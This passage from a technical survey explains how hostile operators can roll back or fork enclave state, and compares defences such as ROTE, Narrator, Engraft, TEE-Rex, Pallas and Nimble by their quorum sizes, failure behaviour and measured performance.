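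To roll the enclave back, the operator first starts it on one machine and stops it again, which produces a file numbered 1 and a counter at 1. The operator keeps a copy of the file and lets the enclave run on to files 2, 3 and 4. The operator then moves the enclave to a second machine, where it has no counter yet, and tells it to shut down. The enclave creates a counter there and raises it to 1. When the operator restarts the enclave with the old file from the first machine, the file's number matches the new counter, so the enclave accepts the file.

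To fork the enclave, the operator moves it right after making the first file and lets it continue on the second machine. The operator then restarts the original on the first machine, where the file and the counter still match. The two copies now run with different histories. Teechan, a payment system whose counters keep it safe on a single machine, would become vulnerable to this attack.

Alder and colleagues propose a defence that deletes the counters on the first machine before anything leaves it, and waits for confirmation. The old files then refer to counters that no longer exist, so the enclave rejects them. Migration enclaves on the two machines attest each other and transfer the counter values and the portable key. The enclave on the second machine creates a new counter at zero and adds the old value to every reading, which avoids repeating thousands of slow increments. The extra work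 made increments 12.3 percent slower and added about half a second to each migration.

The same risk arises for a confidential virtual machine on AMD hardware if its disk key comes from a migration agent while its counter is in one machine's TPM. Deleting the old counter and transferring its value to another machine also requires the first machine to be working. If the first machine fails, its counter is lost, and nothing on the replacement can show which of the surviving files is the latest.

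## Counters kept by a group of machines

ROTE, which Matetic and colleagues published in 2017, keeps each machine's counter in the memory of enclaves on several other machines. Memory does not wear out, and a message between two servers in the same data centre takes about a millisecond, far less time than incrementing one of SGX's own hardware counters. A counter also survives if its own machine breaks down. However, an enclave loses its memory at every restart, and the operator decides when each machine restarts, so most of ROTE's design deals with that problem.

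### Two kinds of enclave on each machine

In ROTE, application enclaves run the services, such as the bank account in the earlier example. Each machine also runs one rollback enclave, a system service that maintains counters for all the application enclaves on that machine. Developers add a library to their applications and never deal with the group directly.

The rollback enclave keeps a local table with a counter for every application enclave on its machine. It also has its own counter, which it raises whenever any of those applications saves. It sends only this counter to the other machines, so the group stores one number per machine. A second table holds the latest counter received from each other rollback enclave.

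The rollback enclave seals its state to disk together with its own counter, which it can later compare with the value stored by the other machines in the group.

### Saving a file

Suppose an application enclave on machine A is about to save file 51, and the counter of A's rollback enclave stands at 7. The save proceeds as follows:

1. The application enclave requests an increment from the rollback enclave on A.
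2. The rollback enclave raises the application's counter to 51 and its own to 8. It signs the 8 and sends it to the rollback enclaves on the other machines.
3. Each of them enters the 8 in its table and returns an echo of the message.
4. Once A has echoes from a quorum, it sends each echo back to the machine it came from.
5. Each machine checks the returned echo against its memory and, if the two agree, sends a final acknowledgement.
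6. When a quorum has acknowledged, A's rollback enclave seals its own state and confirms the new number. The application enclave then saves file 51.

A single round of echoes would not be safe. Keshavarzi and colleagues give an example that also applies to ROTE. Suppose machines B, C and D store A's counter, A is raising it from 7 to 8, and two echoes complete a save. The operator delivers the 8 to D alone, and D records it and sends its echo. The operator then restarts D, which consults B and C to rebuild its table. Neither has received the 8, so both report 7, and D records 7. The operator now delivers the 8 to C, which also sends an echo. A has its two echoes and would treat the save as complete, although only C still stores the 8. The operator can then restart A with its old file and let it consult only B and D, which both report 7.

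The second round blocks this attack because A returns D's echo to D. After the restart, D has no matching entry, so it sends no acknowledgement and A keeps waiting. A machine that acknowledges has not restarted since it sent its echo. A starts the second round only after it has a full quorum of echoes, so all the machines that acknowledge held the value 8 at the same moment. If one of them restarts later, it can recover the value from the others.

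The drawback is that the same quorum has to answer twice. Keshavarzi and colleagues call the protocol safe but not live, since failures and slow messages can always prevent any given quorum from answering twice in a row.

ROTE also shares a weakness with single-machine counters. It raises the counter before the application saves its file, so a power cut between the two steps can leave the application permanently stuck.

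### Reading the counter and restarting

When an application enclave restarts, it gets its sealed file from the operator's system, reads the number inside and requests the current number from the rollback enclave on its machine. Before answering from its own table, the rollback enclave checks that it is up to date by collecting its own counter from a quorum of the group. *Narrator* (Niu, Peng and colleagues, 2022), which describes a similar later system, explains that this check is needed because the operator may have started two copies of the local service and connected the application to the one that has fallen behind.

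A rollback enclave that restarts has lost both its tables and the session keys it used to talk to the group. It recovers in four steps:

1. It establishes new session keys with the other rollback enclaves.
2. It obtains its sealed state from the operator's system and reads the counter stored in it.
3. It requests its own counter from the others, along with the counters they hold for the rest of the group.
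4. It takes the highest value for its own counter and compares it with the one in the file. If they match, it rebuilds its table and resumes work. If not, it stops.

The session keys serve as an ephemeral identity, which is supposed to keep clones out of the group. When a new instance establishes keys with the group, any older instance on the same machine is left with outdated keys and can no longer take part.

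### How many machines must answer

Let n be the number of machines in the group and q the quorum size. Up to f machines may be compromised, meaning an attacker has broken the hardware protection of their enclaves, and up to u may be unreachable or restarting.

To keep working when u machines do not answer, the group can wait for at most n − u answers, so q = n − u. Two quorums of this size share at least 2q − n = n − 2u members. Up to f of the shared members may be compromised and return an outdated number, so the overlap has to contain at least f + 1:

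n − 2u ≥ f + 1, and therefore n ≥ f + 2u + 1.

ROTE uses the smallest group that satisfies this, with n = f + 2u + 1 and q = n − u = f + u + 1. The overlap is then 2(f + u + 1) − (f + 2u + 1) = f + 1, as required, so at least one machine in it is honest and has the latest number. Since each counter carries its owner's signature, a compromised machine can replay an old number but cannot forge a higher one for another machine. The highest validly signed value is therefore the correct one.

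If no machine is compromised, the formula gives 2u + 1, the usual group size for tolerating crashes. If f equals u, it gives 3f + 1, the usual size for tolerating Byzantine faults. A compromised machine that stays silent also counts as unreachable, so it can help stop the group even when it cannot deceive the other machines. The general lower bound on the number of replicas also depends on how many can restart.

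### A group of four

With f = 1 and u = 1, the group has four machines, A to D, and needs three answers. If the operator separates A and B from C and D, neither side can collect three answers, so both sides halt and the history does not fork.

Suppose D is also compromised and answers both sides. A, B and D now form a quorum of three, while the other side has only C and D. Two simultaneous quorums would need six answers, but three honest machines answering once each and one compromised machine answering twice supply only five. A second compromised machine would supply the sixth, and both sides could continue.

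Restarting the machines one at a time does no harm. If D restarts, A, B and C still hold its counter, and their three answers are enough. But the group tolerates only one unreachable machine, and D is now that machine, so D cannot recover until all three have answered.

If the operator restarts C and D together, only A and B keep their state. C and D can each get at most two of the three answers they need, so neither recovers. A and B cannot reach three either. No state has been rolled back, but the group has stopped and cannot resume until someone sets it up again. The same would happen to an honest operator whose machines share a faulty power supply.

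### The security claim

Matetic and colleagues claim that an attacker can violate integrity only by resetting "all participating platforms to their initial state", which they call an all-or-nothing rollback in their slides. Restarting some of the machines, dividing the network or supplying old files may halt the service, but should never make an application accept old state. The claim holds only if at most f machines are compromised and the group was set up correctly.

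Niu and colleagues report that an attacker can use ROTE's restart protocol to create two systems running in parallel, and then roll back or fork the applications that rely on them. Their own restart protocol keeps ROTE's session keys but requires a member to contact the other members before it establishes keys with a newcomer. The member continues only if enough of them answer, which confirms that its own keys are still valid. A member that the group has already replaced would fail this check, so it could not admit newcomers to a rival group.

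Keshavarzi and colleagues nevertheless described ROTE as safe in 2025. This is compatible with Niu and colleagues' finding, because Keshavarzi and colleagues consider replicas that crash, restart and roll back, but not replicas that run twice at the same time. The two-round exchange can be sound even though the procedure for readmitting members is flawed. If the operator can clone enclaves, Niu and colleagues' finding applies, and ROTE's claim is not reliable without such a repair.

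### When one operator owns every machine

Even a repaired ROTE does not protect against a reset of every machine in the group, which its security claim excludes. Such a reset is hard for an intruder who has taken over a few servers, but an operator who owns all the machines can cause one in a minute by cutting the power.

After the power cut, no rollback enclave has a quorum to consult, so none recovers, and the operator cannot resume from an old state. The operator needs a new group, whose counters start at zero. An application's old files, numbered 40 or 50, do not match at first, but the counter rises again as the application saves. When it reaches 40, the old file numbered 40 would match, unless the files also record which group numbered them.

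A sole owner attacking ROTE must therefore cause a complete outage, which clients can notice, and then get a new group set up. If the owner can set up the group without anyone's consent, the only remaining safeguard is that someone might ask about the outage.

If another company hosted one of the machines, the operator could no longer reset all of them. This helps only if no new group can form without the outside machine. Otherwise, the operator can leave it out and start a new group with only its own machines.

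Gregor and colleagues considered ROTE less robust than a hardware counter because ROTE holds its counters in memory, while a hardware counter keeps its value when all the machines lose power. *ADAM-CS* (Martin, Lian and colleagues, 2021) is a compromise that spreads the work over TPM counters on several machines. Niu and colleagues say it can handle thousands of increments per second, but note that an attacker can still roll back roughly the last 10 milliseconds of updates. Hartono and colleagues, who returned to a single hardware counter in 2024, thought both ROTE and ADAM-CS were too complex for wide adoption.

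### What the extra messages cost

On a local network, ROTE adds 1 to 2 milliseconds to each save, a small fraction of the time SGX's hardware counters took. Matetic and colleagues measured groups of up to four machines there and simulated groups of up to 20, in which reads and updates each took less than about 3.2 milliseconds.

In geographically distributed groups of two to six machines, an update took between about 0.2 and 1.4 seconds, so most of these groups were probably slower than the hardware counter that ROTE was meant to replace. An update needs two round trips, and each lasts until the slowest machine in the quorum answers. A group spread over independent owners would therefore work much better with machines in the same city than with machines on different continents.

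### A group that is forked from the start

All these checks compare a machine's number with the numbers its group holds, so they cannot detect that the operator set up two complete groups on the same machines at the start, as in the earlier example with ten enclaves.

With two groups of rollback enclaves, an operator can give an application's file 50 two successors. The operator starts two copies of the application enclave and connects one to each group. Both groups confirm number 50 and raise it to 51, and each copy saves its own file 51. At every later restart, the operator only needs to reconnect each copy to the same group. The two groups never need to communicate, so the fork can last as long as the machines do.

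ROTE relies on a trusted administrator to ensure that only one group forms. If the operator appoints the administrator, this does not protect the customer from the operator. If the administrator is independent, the customer has to trust one more party, though that party is needed only for the set-up and not for the millions of increments that follow.

### Narrator

Narrator, by Niu and colleagues, replaces the administrator with a blockchain, a public append-only record that many parties maintain jointly. It uses the blockchain only while the group forms, because recording every save there would incur a fee each time and confirmation takes minutes on Ethereum and up to an hour on Bitcoin.

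Narrator runs one state enclave on each machine, which does the job of ROTE's rollback enclave. The set-up goes through four steps:

1. One state enclave acts as leader. It and each of the others attest one another and open secure channels.
2. Every state enclave generates a key pair and sends the public key to the leader, which distributes the complete list.
3. Each state enclave looks up an identifier on the blockchain and stops if it finds an entry. The identifier is a hash of its sealing key, so every copy of the same program on the same machine has the same one.
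4. If there is no entry, the state enclave writes one that contains the identifier and a hash of the key list. It starts work only when it receives proof that the blockchain has accepted the entry.

The operator may choose the leader, because the choice does not affect security. The operator also controls the network, so in step 3 it could show a clone of the state enclave a copy of the blockchain from before the first enclave registered. The clone would then proceed to step 4, but only the holder of the original key can change an existing entry on the blockchain. The clone has generated a different key, so it never receives the proof it needs.

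If a state enclave crashes during step 4, after sending its entry but before receiving the proof, it can never join a group on that machine, because an accidental crash looks the same on the blockchain as an attempt to start a second copy. Niu and colleagues accept this because the set-up happens only once.

The blockchain entry also prevents an attack that ROTE allows when one operator owns all the machines. The operator can still cut the power to all of them, but their identifiers remain on the blockchain, so the same program cannot form a fresh group on them. The same rule means that an honest operator who loses too many machines at once may lose the data permanently. Narrator needs n = 2f + 1 state enclaves, where f now counts those that have crashed or not finished recovering, and it does not tolerate compromised enclaves. A group of five machines cannot recover if it loses three together,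 yet Niu and colleagues advise putting the whole group in one data centre for speed, where a single power failure could stop all five.

The identifier belongs to a machine, so the blockchain does not stop the operator from registering another group on other machines. This is tolerable for SGX applications that seal their files to one machine, because a copy elsewhere cannot open them. But if a confidential virtual machine's disk key moves with it, the operator could start a copy on the other machines, and the group there would have no record of the original.

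### How Narrator saves state

Like ROTE, Narrator uses two rounds of messages, and a machine acknowledges the second only if it still has the first in memory. Narrator's group stores a hash of the application's current state and the request it is about to carry out, whereas ROTE's group stores a number.

This is Memoir's method, with the group's memory replacing the protected chip. The application enclave seals the state and the request to disk, and then the group records the hash. The application executes the request and releases the answer only after both steps are complete. After a power cut, it can run the same request again, which avoids the problem in ROTE where the counter has increased but no saved file matches it.

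A state enclave that restarts has to deal with half-finished saves. It collects the latest hashes from at least f + 1 members, picks the most recent one for itself, and records it with the group again under a higher sequence number. This ensures that f + 1 members hold it. If the state enclave finds two different hashes that are equally recent, it stops.

Niu and colleagues tested groups of five with 10 kilobytes of application state:

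| System | Time per save | Saves per second |
|---|---|---|
| TPM counter | 12.24 ms | 81 |
| ROTE | 4.32 ms | 231 |
| Narrator, basic | similar to ROTE | 231 |
| Narrator, batched | slightly longer | 5,880 |

The batched version of Narrator is about 25 times as fast as ROTE because it combines up to 60 saves by different applications into one exchange and attaches the second round of each exchange to the first round of the next. With batches of 10, throughput drops to 1,730 saves per second. The blockchain and the safer restart don't contribute to the speedup, since the basic version of Narrator has both and is no faster than ROTE. Niu and colleagues say that batching would work in ROTE as well. An application that has to finish one save before starting the next would benefit little from batching, because it still waits at least 4 milliseconds for each save.

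In the basic version, a save took 3.87 milliseconds with three state enclaves and 5.88 milliseconds with eleven. When Niu and colleagues raised the simulated round-trip time from about 1 to 20 milliseconds, a save took between 44 and 51 milliseconds, mostly because each save needs two round trips.

The tests used four desktop computers, so the larger groups had several state enclaves on one machine. Niu and colleagues did not implement the blockchain part. The tests therefore measured only a group that already existed, not the overhead or reliability of the set-up, which is Narrator's main contribution to security.

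### Designs from 2025 and 2026

TEE-Rex, a system by Keshavarzi and colleagues, does not need the same quorum to answer twice. Every replica has an incarnation number that rises with each restart. In the example with machines B, C and D, D would send C its new incarnation number when it consulted C after the restart. C's later answer to A would include that number. A would see that D's echo came from an earlier incarnation, discard it and wait for a valid answer from D or another machine. The replicas store the incarnation numbers among themselves, so TEE-Rex needs no hardware counter.

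*Pallas and Aegis* (Decouchant, Kozhaya and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that gives each machine only one voting enclave at a time, however many clones it runs. The replicas use consensus to vote on a common order of operations. Whenever an enclave restarts, it generates a fresh random identifier and applies to join, and the other replicas vote on the application like any transaction. If one machine submits several applications for the same period, only the earliest counts, and the new enclave starts voting when the next period begins. In tests on Amazon's cloud, with replicas in different regions, the protocol achieved up to 41 percent more throughput than existing ones.

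The design by Decouchant and colleagues needs 2f + 2u + 1 replicas, where f, unlike in ROTE, counts machines that have a hostile owner but intact enclaves. If a single hostile operator owns all the machines, their number exceeds f, so the guarantee does not cover that case.

Neither design solves group formation, because both still need somebody other than the operator to vouch for the first list of members. TEE-Rex starts from a fixed set of replicas with authenticated connections between them. Decouchant and colleagues assume a public key infrastructure, an outside authority that tells the participants which keys belong to whom.

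## How many replicas are needed when any of them can be restarted

ROTE and Narrator use one group of enclaves to protect the files of other enclaves. Some designs for services that already run as several replicas assume that no such help is needed. The hardware prevents the operator from changing what a replica computes, so these designs assume that the operator can do no worse than stop it, and that a crash-tolerant protocol with 2f + 1 replicas is enough. *Avocado*, which describes a replicated storage system, argues explicitly that enclaves reduce Byzantine behaviour to ordinary crashes. *Engraft* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2022) found similar assumptions behind several other systems and tested them.

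The argument fails for replicas that reload their state from disk. Crash-tolerant protocols rely on each replica to keep its promises after a restart, but an operator can erase the record of a promise by supplying an old state file.

### Raft inside enclaves

Raft is a widely used protocol for replicas that may crash. One replica acts as leader, adds each client request to a numbered log and copies the entry to the others. An entry is committed once a majority of replicas have stored it. Raft divides time into numbered terms, with at most one leader in each. A candidate needs votes from a majority to become leader. Each replica votes at most once per term, and only for a candidate whose log is at least as recent as its own. To follow these rules after a restart, every replica saves the current term, its vote and its log to disk.

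A rolled-back replica can break the voting rule by voting twice in the same term. If it helps elect one leader, restarts from a file it saved before voting, and then helps elect another, the term has two leaders, which Raft's rules are supposed to prevent.

Wang and colleagues searched for such failures systematically. They added 17 kinds of tampering to a formal description of Raft and used a model checker, a program that explores possible sequences of events, to look for violations of Raft's four safety properties. Eight kinds produced violations. Encrypting and authenticating files and messages prevents five of them. The other three are rollbacks: restoring an earlier term, erasing a vote and shortening the log. Restoring an earlier term and erasing a vote each violated all four properties. The search stopped after 20 billion states per configuration, so it does not prove that the remaining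 nine kinds of tampering are harmless.

Restarting a replica with a shortened log can erase a request that the service has already confirmed. In one sequence the model checker found, replica 1 leads a group of five and copies a new entry to replicas 2 and 3. Three of the five now hold the entry, so it is committed. The operator then restarts replica 1 with an older log. Replicas 1, 4 and 5 now lack the entry and can elect replica 5 as leader. Replica 5 puts a different request at the same position in the log and overwrites the committed entry on replicas 2 and 3. A single restart causes this loss, although Raft with five replicas should survive two crashes.

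Engraft, Wang and colleagues' repaired version of Raft, stores each replica's term, vote and a running hash of its log in the memory of the other replicas. The encrypted log stays on disk. To save a change, a replica sends it to the others and then confirms that the ones that replied still hold it, much as ROTE does with its counters. After a restart, the replica collects f + 1 copies of this state, adopts the latest one and checks the log on its disk against the hash. Engraft needs 2f + 1 machines and assumes that a hostile operator controls at most f of them.

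With three replicas in one data centre, Engraft handled 33,000 requests per second, compared with 218,000 for ordinary Raft outside enclaves. Much of the slowdown comes from using enclaves. In a test with five replicas in three data centres, ordinary Raft handled about 76,000 requests per second. Running it in enclaves with an encrypted log cut this to 30,000, and adding rollback protection cut it to 17,000.

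### One restarted replica and two decisions

A better voting rule alone cannot avoid this problem. A proof on Decentralized Thoughts, a blog on distributed computing, shows that agreement can require as many replicas when they merely restart as when they are Byzantine. In the proof, three replicas, A, B and C, must all choose the same value, 0 or 1. If all working replicas start with the same value, they must choose it. One replica may fail, so the other two must be able to decide without it.

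The proof rests on these assumptions:

- The network is partially synchronous. It may delay messages for an unknown period, after which every message arrives within a fixed time. During the delay, a replica cannot distinguish a slow replica from a crashed one.
- B runs the correct code but has no trusted storage, so a restart returns it to its initial state.
- B's operator can restart it and block any of its messages.
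- The operator can give B either value as input, because B's initial state does not fix the input. In a real service, this means that two clients, or one client with a choice of requests, can send B different inputs.
- The other replicas still accept B as the same member after a restart.

A starts with 1 and C with 0, and the network delays every message between them. The attack then takes two steps:

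1. The operator starts B with input 1 and lets it communicate only with A. From A's side, this looks exactly like a run in which C has crashed and both working replicas started with 1. A cannot wait for C, so it chooses 1.
2. The operator restarts B with input 0 and lets it communicate only with C. This looks to C like a run in which A has crashed and both working replicas started with 0, so C chooses 0.

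By the time the delayed messages arrive, A and C have already made different decisions. B followed the protocol both times, but restarting it let the operator make it act like a Byzantine replica and give A and C different answers. Running two clones of B would have the same effect without a restart.

The argument extends to larger groups. If n is at most 3f, the replicas fit into three sets of at most f members each, and the operator can treat the middle set as it treated B. Agreement therefore requires n ≥ 3f + 1, the limit that Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer proved for Byzantine replicas in 1988. The operator in this proof is weaker than a real one because it can restore only B's initial state, not later saved states.

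Engraft uses 2f + 1 machines, which is below this limit, but it doesn't meet all of the proof's requirements. Keshavarzi and colleagues point out that it has the same liveness problem as ROTE, because the same replicas have to answer twice.

### A new identity after every restart

The proof fails if the other replicas can recognise that B has restarted, which ephemeral identities make possible. After the restart in step 2, B signs with a new key that is not on C's membership list, so C ignores it. C then has to wait for A's messages, and A and C cannot reach different decisions. This brings the required number of replicas back to 2f + 1, provided the hardware prevents the operator from restoring the memory of a running enclave. Otherwise the operator could bring back an old state along with its key.

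A replica that restarts now counts as a new member, so every reboot becomes a reconfiguration. The group has to update its list of keys and give the new member a copy of the current state, and all replicas and clients must use the same list. Suppose A still lists B's old key, C has switched to the new one, and the operator has kept the old instance of B running. A and the old B then form a majority of the three replicas, and so do C and the new B. To prevent this, a majority of the members on the old list has to approve each change before the new member's vote counts.

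With five replicas, the group can replace two members that reboot together, because the other three are still a majority. If three reboot together, the remaining two still have the state in memory but can't approve a new membership list, so the group halts. Decentralized Thoughts notes that, in general, f + 1 of the 2f + 1 replicas must stay up. Otherwise, someone outside the group has to vouch for a new list, and the whole group's security then depends on that party. If that party is the operator, it can choose the members and start them from any state.

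Some deployed systems accept these limits. Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework, a platform for replicated services in enclaves, uses reconfiguration to handle restarts, and so does Nimble.

### Counting suspicious replicas

With ephemeral identities, every restarted replica is treated as a new one, even if its disk is up to date. *RR* (Dinis, Druschel and Rodrigues, 2023) instead lets a restarted replica take part immediately but gives its answers less weight. In its restart-rollback model, a replica always runs the correct code but may restart with genuine but outdated state. A restarted replica therefore marks its answers as suspicious until it has compared its state with that of enough other replicas and fetched anything it lacks. A client that receives suspicious answers waits for additional replies.

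The model uses three numbers. F is the number of replicas that may be unreachable at once, M is the largest number that an attacker can roll back, and s is the number of suspicious answers to a particular read. The smallest sizes that Dinis and colleagues propose are:

- group size N = max(M, F) + F + 1
- write quorum = max(M, F) + 1
- read quorum = F + min(s, M) + 1

A completed write has missed at most F replicas, and rollbacks can erase it from at most min(s, M) of the replicas that received it. A read that collects F + min(s, M) + 1 answers therefore reaches at least one replica that still has the write. The write quorum is larger than M, so a write survives even if the attacker rolls back as many replicas as the model allows.

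For M = 4 and F = 2, the group needs seven replicas and each write must reach five. Reads need only three answers when no replica has restarted recently. If three have restarted recently, reads need six answers, so at most one replica can be unreachable.

If M and F both equal f, the formula gives a group of 2f + 1, below the limit of 3f + 1. The group can be smaller because reads may stall. In a group of this size, a read can finish only while no more than f replicas in total are unreachable or suspicious. Dinis and colleagues also derive the group size needed for reads to always finish, even when F replicas are unreachable and M are suspicious. That size is M + 2F + 1, which is again 3f + 1 when both numbers equal f.

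In their tests, a simple read-and-write store built on this model handled about 200,000 reads or 110,000 writes per second, the same as a version that tolerates only crashes. The Byzantine version handled 30,000 reads or 2,000 writes. For a service in which all replicas execute the same operations in the same order, the new model reached 65,000 updates per second and the Byzantine version 20,000. No replicas restarted during these tests. In separate tests, reads became slower as more replicas restarted, and eventually slower than in the crash-tolerant version.

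However, Keshavarzi and colleagues found that the store can return an old value even if the number of rollbacks stays within the limit. This can happen when a writer counts an acknowledgement from a replica that has since restarted and lost the write. ROTE prevents the same problem with a second round of messages. A corrected store would need an additional check on writes, so the measured write speeds are probably somewhat too high.

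### The cost of honest restarts

Keshavarzi and colleagues worked out exactly when restarts push the group size from 2f + 1 towards 3f + 1. They studied a register, which is a single stored value that clients can read and overwrite, on a network with no limit on message delays. Their bound uses these quantities:

- n is the number of replicas.
- k is the largest number of faulty replicas. A replica is faulty if it stops for good, keeps crashing forever or rolls back.
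- r is the largest number of those faulty replicas that roll back.
- b is the largest number of healthy replicas that restart at some point, with their state intact, and eventually stay up.

A register that is always safe and live exists if and only if n ≥ 2k + min(b, r) + 1.

When two replicas may be faulty and both may roll back (k = r = 2), the group needs five replicas if no healthy replica ever restarts, six if one does and seven if two or more do. If every restart is a sign of failure, the group can stop using any replica that has restarted. If healthy replicas also restart, for example for software updates, the group needs extra replicas because it cannot tell a routine reboot from an attack, and excluding every restarted replica may leave too few.

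In one of their algorithms, writes must reach n − k of the n replicas, reads must collect answers from k + 1, and a replica that has restarted never answers another read. The two quorums add up to n + 1, so they share at least one replica. That replica answered the read, so it has never restarted and still has the latest value. The algorithm remains safe however many replicas restart, but it stops working once fewer than k + 1 have been running without interruption. In a service that runs for years, this will eventually happen because every machine reboots at some point.

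TEE-Rex therefore lets restarted replicas back in. It needs n ≥ d + c + 1 replicas, where c is the number that crash at least once and d is the number among them that never become stable again. Writes need n − d replicas and reads need d + 1. Each replica keeps a list of the highest incarnation numbers it has received from the others. After a restart, it recovers as follows:

1. It marks its state as stale and stops answering reads and ordinary writes.
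2. It retrieves its previous incarnation number from d + 1 replicas, adds one and stores the result with n − d replicas. It does this in two stages, so that a crash halfway through cannot make it use the same number twice.
3. It requests the full state from d + 1 replicas and sends them its new number, which lets writers discard any acknowledgement from before the restart.
4. It adopts the latest value it receives and resumes normal work.

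In a group of five with d = 1 and c = 3, writes need four replicas and reads need two. If replica 1 fails permanently and replicas 2 and 3 restart together, only replicas 4 and 5 are still working normally, but replica 2 has to store its new incarnation number with four replicas. If restarting replicas ignored all messages, 2 and 3 would wait for each other forever. TEE-Rex avoids this by letting them store each other's incarnation numbers while they recover. Replica 2 can then use replicas 2, 3, 4 and 5 for the write, as can replica 3, and both can read the state from 4 and 5.

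If replica 4 restarted at the same time, only replica 5 could answer reads, and the group would halt. This matches the formula, since c would rise to 4 and the group would need six members. TEE-Rex also works if every replica restarts occasionally, as long as restarts are at least 12 times the maximum message delay apart. An operator who restarts replicas more often than that can stop the service but cannot make it return old data.

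When nothing crashes, each read or write in TEE-Rex takes four message delays, the same as in a register that tolerates only crashes. Keshavarzi and colleagues give proofs for TEE-Rex but report no measurements of an implementation.

### Pallas and Aegis

TEE-Rex does not cover clones, and a register is simpler than a service whose replicas must agree on the order of operations. Pallas, a 2026 protocol by Decouchant and colleagues, handles clones and supports such a service. It gives each machine one voting enclave at a time and needs 2f + 2u + 1 replicas, where f is the number of machines with a hostile owner and u is the number of enclaves that are down at the same time. Tolerating one of each requires five replicas, and tolerating two of each requires nine.

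After the replicas vote to readmit restarted enclaves, a component called Aegis activates all the approved requests together at the end of a session. In the basic design, a session lasts for f + u + 1 leaders' turns. Replicas stop ordinary voting during the switch, so none can vote on new operations under the old list while helping to install the new one.

If more than u enclaves crash together, the hostile machines can block normal voting by staying silent. Pallas then uses a separate recovery procedure that doesn't depend on any enclave's memory. The host machines keep signed records of past decisions on disk and use them to find the latest state and agree on a new membership list. The procedure needs signed answers from 2f + u + 1 machines, but f hostile machines may refuse to answer, and the remaining f + 2u + 1 are enough only if f ≤ u. With f = u = 1, four of the five machines have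 to answer.

This procedure allows a group to recover even if every enclave restarts, which ephemeral identities alone do not. However, an enclave cannot verify that the records on its host's disk are the latest, so the procedure is safe only because at most f owners are hostile and the others supply up-to-date records.

Decouchant and colleagues measured how much restarts slow down groups without hostile machines. With seven replicas and up to three rejoining in every session, throughput fell by 13 percent and latency rose from 29 to 34 milliseconds. With 41 replicas and 20 rejoining, throughput fell by 69 percent and latency tripled to 1.9 seconds. Without restarts, Pallas was about as fast as the unprotected protocol it builds on.

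### Chimera

*Chimera*, from June 2026, returns to 2f + 1 replicas under narrower assumptions. At most f replicas may fail or come under attack at the same time, and the design does not cover cloning attacks. Cloning would be a threat because each replica seals a permanent key to disk, and a clone could use the same key.

Chimera uses a monotonic counter to protect a replica's term and vote, which change rarely. A restarted replica must recover both exactly, and the other replicas have no reliable record of them. The log changes with every request, but a majority of the replicas hold each committed entry, so a restarted replica can recover those entries from the others without a counter.

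The counter also solves the power-cut problem that affects ordinary counters. Chimera raises the counter by one whenever the term rises by one, so the two always match. Suppose the power fails after the counter has reached 8 but before the replica has saved its vote for term 8. The replica takes the term from the counter, resumes in term 8 and abstains from voting until the next term, so it may lose one vote but cannot vote twice. A second counter records whether the replica was the leader when it stopped. If so, the replica moves to a new term, obtains the support of f + 1 replicas, adopts the most recent log among them and continues as leader without waiting for an ordinary election.

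The designers compared recovery methods on 21 confidential virtual machines, restarting ten of them with 5 gigabytes of log entries each:

| Recovery method | Time for one replica to rejoin |
|---|---|
| Reload from disk without rollback protection | 6.15 s |
| Chimera | 6.43 s |
| Chimera without its faster catch-up | 18.01 s |
| Recover from the other replicas' memory | 24.53 s, plus a wait of two terms |
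| Rejoin as a new member through reconfiguration | 117.02 s |

Reconfiguration took longest because the new member had to rebuild its state from scratch, and the delay would grow with the amount of data.

In normal operation with three replicas on a local network, Chimera's throughput was 68 percent higher than that of the version without rollback protection. The gain comes from confirming requests before writing them to disk, which is reasonable if at most f replicas fail together. If a power cut stopped the whole group, requests already confirmed to clients could be lost. The prototype's counters carry a similar risk because they come from a successor to Narrator and depend on a group of machines rather than a chip.

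### When too many replicas restart together

The designs differ most in what happens when their assumptions fail. The table lists groups meant to withstand two faults of each kind they cover and shows what happens to each group if three replicas restart at once.

| Design | Replicas | If three restart together |
|---|---|---|
| Engraft | 5 | The two survivors cannot supply the three copies that recovery needs |
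| Restart-rollback model | 5, or 7 if reads must always finish | Recovers if the disks are current, but may lose confirmed writes if the operator rolls back all three |
| TEE-Rex | 5 | Halts, but returns no old data |
| Pallas | 9 | The hosts agree on a new membership list from their signed records |
| Chimera | 5 | Outside its assumptions |

A group built on the restart-rollback model can use its disks to recover from an outage that no attacker caused, which a group that relies only on its members' memory cannot do. But if an attacker rolls back more than M replicas, the group can accept old state without any warning. Halting is probably better for a service that guards PINs, while a service that holds the only copy of important records might reasonably choose to recover from disk despite that risk.

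Adding replicas does not help if the same operator owns all of them, because all these designs assume a limit on how many machines the adversary can control or restart at once. Dinis and colleagues advise setting M to at least the largest number of replicas that any one owner controls. In their example, ten replicas run in four data centres. One provider has two centres with two replicas each, and two other providers each have one centre with three replicas. Any one centre may fail, so F is 3, and the largest owner controls four replicas, so M is 4. The formula then requires eight replicas, so the group's ten are enough. If the largest provider colluded with one of the others, they would control seven replicas, so M would be 7 and the group would need eleven.

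## Ledgers that record the latest state

An operator who owns every machine can exceed any limit on how many of them may restart. Even then, Nimble (Angel et al., 2023) prevents old state from passing as current, but it stops permanently if too many of its enclaves restart at once.

Nimble is a ledger, an append-only record whose latest entry comes with proof that it is the latest. An application keeps its state in any ordinary storage service, which the operator may control, and records only a hash of that state in the ledger. After a restart, the application fetches the state and the latest hash and checks that they match.

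### Writing an entry and reading it back

Each application has its own ledger and its own signing key. Suppose the ledger has 50 entries. To save a new state, the application hashes the state, signs the hash together with the ledger's name and the number 51, and sends Nimble a request to append the result at position 51. Nimble rejects the request if 51 is not the next free position.

To find the latest entry after a restart, the application sends Nimble a nonce, a random number that it has never used before. It gets back an entry, the entry's position and a receipt, which is a set of signatures covering all of these. Angel and colleagues have the application make three checks:

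- The receipt must cover the new nonce. Otherwise the operator could return last week's receipt.
- The entry must carry the application's own signature. The operator can also send requests to the ledger, and without this check it could append a state it had made up.
- The position in that signature must match the position in the receipt. Otherwise the operator could append the genuine entry 40 again as entry 51, and the old state would become the latest.

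If any check fails, the application stops. The signing key has to survive restarts, but the application can safely seal it to disk because the key never changes.

### A crash between the two writes

The application writes its state to storage before appending the hash to the ledger. Power can fail between the two steps, so the application stores the position and the signature along with the state. If storage holds copy 51 and the ledger ends at 50, the application completes the interrupted save by appending the hash of copy 51. If the original request was only delayed, Nimble receives two requests for position 51 and accepts one.

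A hostile operator could instead hide copy 51, restart the application from copy 50 and give it a different input, which produces a second copy numbered 51. Both copies would match an ordinary counter, but only one can match the hash in entry 51. As in Memoir, the application has to withhold its answer until the ledger has recorded the hash.

### Endorsers and receipts

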